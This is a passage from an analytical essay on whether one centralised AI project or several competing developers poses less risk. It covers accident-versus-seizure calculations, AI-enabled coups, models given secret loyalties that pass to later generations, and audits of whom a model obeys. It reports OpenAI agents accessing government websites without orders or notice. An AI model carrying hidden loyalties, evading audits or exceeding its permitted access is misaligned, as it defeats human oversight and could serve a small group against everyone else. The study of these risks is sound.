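Both companies seem to believe that progress could become too fast to be safe, and the argument about perplexity could be an honest technical disagreement. But they also have competing interests in the answer. A limit on perplexity would constrain a company more if it relies on better text prediction than if it relies on reinforcement learning, so each could prefer a different measure even if they agreed about the danger. Kaplan's objections might be correct and also convenient for Anthropic. An outside body could test his objections by checking whether models with the same perplexity differ widely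 in dangerous abilities, such as hacking.

Publishing the figures would also show competitors who is ahead, which makes a race more dangerous in the 2013 model. A limit is hard to trust without some measurement, but the evaluators already inside both companies could report whether each was within the limit without publishing the figures. If the companies then kept to the limit under inspection alone, even when one of them was about to fall behind, assurance would have been enough. If one of them broke it or demanded an exemption, the others would need a regulator with the power to stop it. American inspections and penalties would still not apply to Moonshot or DeepSeek, so unless China accepted a similar limit, the companies could keep to theirs only as long as they were willing to let their lead over Chinese developers shrink.

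## Whether accidents or seizure of power is the greater danger

Merging the competitors into one project would end the race between them and leave only one developer that could cause a catastrophe by mistake. But the people who ran it would have AI that nobody else could match. They might use it for a *power seizure*, in which a small group uses AI to take lasting control of a state or the world. A single project is therefore safer only if it lowers the risk of accidents more than it raises the risk of seizure.

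### A worked comparison

The figures here are an illustration, since nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.97^5, or 14.1%. A single project has only its own 3% chance of an accident. But suppose that, if it avoids an accident, it has a further chance s of seizing power, while five developers would keep each other from doing so. If both outcomes are equally bad, the single project is safer only if

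0.97 × (1 − s) > 0.97^5

This simplifies to s < 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11.5%. The limit moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Accident risk with five developers | One project is safer if its seizure risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 3%, outcomes equally bad | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 8.8% | 6.0% |
| All of it comes from a shared flaw | 3% | 0% |
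| Racing doubles the risk at each of the five | 26.6% | 24.3% |
| Racing doubles it at the single project too | 26.6% | 21.9% |
| Seizure is twice as bad as an accident | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| Seizure is half as bad as an accident | 14.1% | 22.9% |

If developers make mostly the same mistakes, merging them prevents few accidents. The best argument for a merger is that it would stop developers from racing each other, but it ends the race only among those that join. An American project that still raced China might take as many risks as the companies did.

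The table also assumes that none of the five developers would seize power, which is too optimistic. If there were a 5% chance that one of them did so despite the others, the limit in the first row would rise from 11.5% to 15.9%. The comparison therefore depends on how much a merger adds to the risk of seizure, which depends on how a seizure would happen.

### How a small group could take control

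Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after three days, partly because elite units would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could replace the people who might refuse. A head of state could press for military AI that puts his or her orders above the law, and loyal AI in the civil service could carry out surveillance and censorship that human officials would have delayed or leaked.

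*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup. The army might openly train its systems to obey one official. Someone might give them a secret loyalty. Or a group with a large advantage in hacking might break into many of them at once and disable them or turn them against the government.

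A coup may not need many machines. 80,000 Hours notes that about 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win if the rest of the army doesn't intervene, whether from confusion, fear of bloodshed or a belief that the coup has already succeeded. These examples are weaker evidence about countries with stronger institutions, and 80,000 Hours grants that mature democracies almost never have coups. But those institutions work partly because many people would have to cooperate to overthrow them.

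A person with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally but favours that person's interests. If the company then used the model to help build the next one, the model could pass on the loyalty. After several generations, the government might buy a system for its ministries or its army without knowing whom the system served. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. An auditor could also look for a loyalty in the training data. The danger is greatest when one company is far ahead, because outsiders would then have to use weaker AI to examine its models.

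There is some evidence that AI can get into government systems unnoticed. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier without the company noticing. Nobody had ordered this, and a website is much easier to reach than a weapon. The incident mainly suggests that a company's leaders may not know what its AI is doing, which is a reason to worry about accidents as well as seizure of power.

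A group could also gain control without a coup if citizens lost their economic leverage. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because people work, pay taxes and can strike. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Some autocracies already resemble this, since they live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that nobody would have to plan such a change. Companies that replaced people with AI would outcompete those that didn't, and could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. According to the paper, all of humanity might lose influence, including the companies' owners.

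Elections might continue throughout. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar imagines an America in which nobody has a job and people vote for the candidate who promises the best handouts. Biased AI systems help the parties choose their candidates, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters accept this because they are getting richer.

This is the most speculative route, but it shows that a right to vote on AI policy protects people only as long as someone has a reason to obey the result.

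### How a small lead could grow

All of these routes are easier for a group whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's, and no such group exists now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, according to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026). But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now.

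*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that under ordinary exponential growth, a leader that is a fixed time ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. If the growth rate itself rises with output, the ratio increases, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose a developer's output is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left before it reaches some physical limit, and its rival is three months behind. With 24 months left, the leader produces 12.5% more than its rival. With three months left it produces twice as much, and with one month left four times as much.

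Nobody knows whether AI research will follow such a curve, or for how long. If it doesn't, developers who are behind can catch up, as open-weight developers have so far done within months. Even a large lead would not automatically give a company control over a country. 80,000 Hours considers it possible that one actor could outgrow the rest of the world combined, but thinks that actor would have to start with more than half of world output (no country now produces more than about a quarter), give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

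*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. Of these accounts, the one about loyal military AI does this best, because AI has replaced the people who could have corrected the abuse. Accounts of gradual economic change leave more time for a response, and nearly everyone, including most of today's powerful people, would have a reason to act.

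### The 23% estimate

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate appeared in November in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works. nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

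More than half of the risk comes from scenarios in which a head of government takes part. The two most likely are that an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Scenarios that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. nonplus puts them this low mainly because a company's own government would probably notice the growing threat and could act against it.

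These figures are one person's guesses. nonplus gives wide ranges and describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make the guesses consistent, but not more accurate. The order of the routes is more useful than the total, because readers can check the reasons behind it against what governments and companies can do.

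The 23% estimate can't be meaningfully compared with the 11.5% limit, because the limit applies only to the extra risk from having one project, whereas the 23% covers all the ways power might become concentrated, including some in which several Western companies compete until the end. The estimate also depends on two assumptions. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that both hold should count only about 14% for these routes.

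The answer depends most on what one assumes about alignment. AI must disobey to escape control, but obedient AI makes a seizure of power much easier, so progress on alignment reduces the first danger and may increase the second. As 80,000 Hours points out, a would-be dictator who suspects that the AI might turn on him has a reason not to attempt a seizure. A single project might therefore look attractive while alignment is unreliable but become more dangerous once its AI obeys, and by then its leaders may be hard to remove.

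### Arguments against a single project

Some opponents compare a single project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts people who meant to use it well. The comparison rests on the claim that most people behave decently because they depend on others of roughly equal power, who can criticise them, refuse to work with them or punish them. A group that controlled the only powerful AI would need nobody's approval, so its members might grow worse after they took charge.

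There is also a moral objection, even if the group stays kind, because everyone else would live at its mercy, as a slave does under a gentle master. An international coalition would be less objectionable than a company or a single country, but citizens would still have to agree to it, and they might have little time if AI were advancing quickly.

People who make this comparison can still accept that a single project might be the best available option, since many developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. 80,000 Hours considers the replies that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents and that AI might make everyone rich, but doesn't find them very convincing. People willing to seize power are more likely than most to have other bad traits, and cruelty can come from spite or ideology as well as from fear. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered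 about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

That regime lasted less than four years. One that relied on AI could last far longer, because strikes and uprisings would achieve little, and AI could go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that if fewer people hold power, fewer value systems will probably shape the future. Tom Davidson, in the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups*, even suggests that one person taking over the world might be worse than AI doing so. But an accident that kills everyone leaves no later generation to recover. People who differ over how likely a dictatorship is to end, or to be tolerable, will choose different rows of the table even if they agree about every probability.

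Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, consider the more practical arguments. A single project would have fewer places for spies to attack and would stop Western companies from racing each other. It could also speed up American development, and the wider lead over China might leave room for caution but might also provoke China to speed up. Bureaucracy could instead slow the project down. In their summary, they find it very unclear whether centralising would be good overall, and tentatively guess that it would be bad because of power concentration. They recommend working to improve whichever arrangement comes about.

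Each additional project is another draw from Bostrom's urn, and so another chance of misaligned AI, but it is also another chance of a discovery that helps prevent it. A single responsible laboratory could publish a reliable way to align AI, or convincing evidence that the usual training methods fail. If each of five laboratories had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 67%. A single project with all their researchers might be more likely than any one of them to make such a discovery, but it could also keep bad news secret more easily.

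A second reply is that competition drives much of the progress in AI, so centralising development would greatly slow that progress and give safety researchers more time. This is plausible for a project whose purpose is caution, but much less so for the "Manhattan Project-like program" recommended to Congress in 2024, which was meant to reach AGI first.

Hadshar and Davidson may be right to treat power concentration as the deciding factor, but the support for their view is less independent than it looks, so it counts for less than agreement among separate groups would. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson, and nonplus's estimate also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

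### A government project or a private one

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers a government to a company for running a single AI project that might acquire the powers of a world government. Corporate boards were not designed to control political power, and nobody has tested whether they can. A chief executive could also outwit the board or collude with it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within a week, even though he had no loyal AI workers to help him.

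But nonplus's estimates support the opposite conclusion. In them, company leaders acting alone account for little of the risk because a government stands in their way. If the government ran the project, the same people would control the strongest AI and the army, and nobody would be left to stop them. Companies can also restrain a government. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War a warning of how these risks will appear. The dispute was over limits that Anthropic wanted to keep on military use of its models. It is odd to rely on an unelected company to protect the constitution, but a state laboratory would probably have had to comply with the department's demands.

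This is also why a remedy for one route can worsen another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to. On nonplus's figures, halving the 8% from company leaders would remove four percentage points from the total. The total would still rise if the same measure increased the other 15% by more than about a quarter.

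### Designs meant to reduce both dangers

Two or three projects under common safety rules may be better than either one or five. In the illustration, a second project adds 2.9 percentage points of accident risk and a fifth adds 2.7, but the benefit of each extra project probably falls much faster. A second project ends the monopoly, while a fifth only makes it a little harder for the others to collude. If a single project had a 10% chance of seizing power, a second would be worth having as long as it brought that chance below about 7.2%.

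Bengio's network of laboratories is one version of this. Hadshar told Qureshi that she and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, the international body set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Governments would jointly supervise AI development and give contracts to several competing developers. Common rules could reduce racing, and no developer would have a monopoly. The arrangement fails if the developers collude, if one of them pulls far ahead, or if the rules contain a mistake that every developer copies.

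Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, accepts a monopoly but would have several countries share it. The design is mainly meant to make the project the only one developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Partner governments could object if one head of state tried to use the AI against opponents. Their objections would carry less weight if all the data centres were in that leader's country, where soldiers could occupy them. Spreading the data centres among the member countries would reduce this risk but would also give spies more sites to attack.

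Another design divides the work by stage. One closely monitored project would do all the *pre-training*, the first and most expensive part of training, and the law would forbid it to do anything else. Private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. Only one organisation could then make the most dangerous mistakes, but it could not charge the public monopoly prices or use AI to lobby politicians. The design would depend heavily on the monitoring, because the project would still hold the strongest model in the world. If someone gave that model a secret loyalty that survived the later training, every company would unknowingly sell models with the same loyalty.

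Authority can also be split within a state. *liberty by design up to speed version* warns that new laws alone could not restrain a president with superintelligent AI, and recommends that legislatures and courts use their own AI to oversee the executive. Hadshar would also give investigative journalists access. This lets more people check power without giving the public a tool for making weapons. But the checks must be independent. Suppose three branches each used AI that had a 50% chance of noticing an illegal plan. All three would miss it 12.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but 50% of the time if they used the same company's model. If the plan were the company's own, the model might also help to hide it.

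A government can also separate the power to stop AI from the power to use it. Preventing accidents requires a body that can halt a dangerous training run, but that body doesn't need powerful AI of its own. A licensing agency is one example, and Buterin's emergency switch, which would stop every large AI chip or none, is another. The power to halt AI selectively is riskier, because a president who could stop every laboratory except a favoured one could create a single project without announcing it.

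### Checking whom an AI obeys

Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but objects that this would be hard to arrange and that a close race leaves less time for safety. Cotra is more interested in two other rules, one of which would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage. This would reduce the risk of a seizure of power but increase misuse. For example, it would have prevented Anthropic from reserving Mythos for selected defenders. As a compromise, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing dangerous models only with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors.

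The second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone from secretly training them to do otherwise. A law-abiding AI would refuse to help with an obvious coup, but it would be less useful against a leader who first changed the law or filled the courts with supporters. The German emergency decree of 1933 was formally legal, and an AI trained only to follow the law might have enforced it. Developers could train models to refuse certain acts, such as cancelling elections or firing on peaceful protesters, even when those acts are legal, but the developers would then be setting limits on the state.

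Both rules need an outsider to check that they are followed. To find out whom a model obeys, an auditor would have to compare the company's published principles with the data and instructions it actually used in training, and test the model in situations where its supposed loyalties conflict. The auditor would also have to confirm that the model it tested was the one in use, and check again after every update. Such audits reduce both dangers, because they could also reveal a model that had developed harmful goals by accident. They are weakest when one company has a large lead, or when it limits the auditor's access, as Apollo says OpenAI has done.

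Audit findings also have to reach someone who isn't part of the plot. Under the White House accord, an auditor who found a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would report to a committee of the company's board. If auditors reported only to the executive branch, findings about a model loyal to the president would go to the president's own appointees. Sending the findings to Congress and the courts as well would make it harder for either a company or a president to suppress them.
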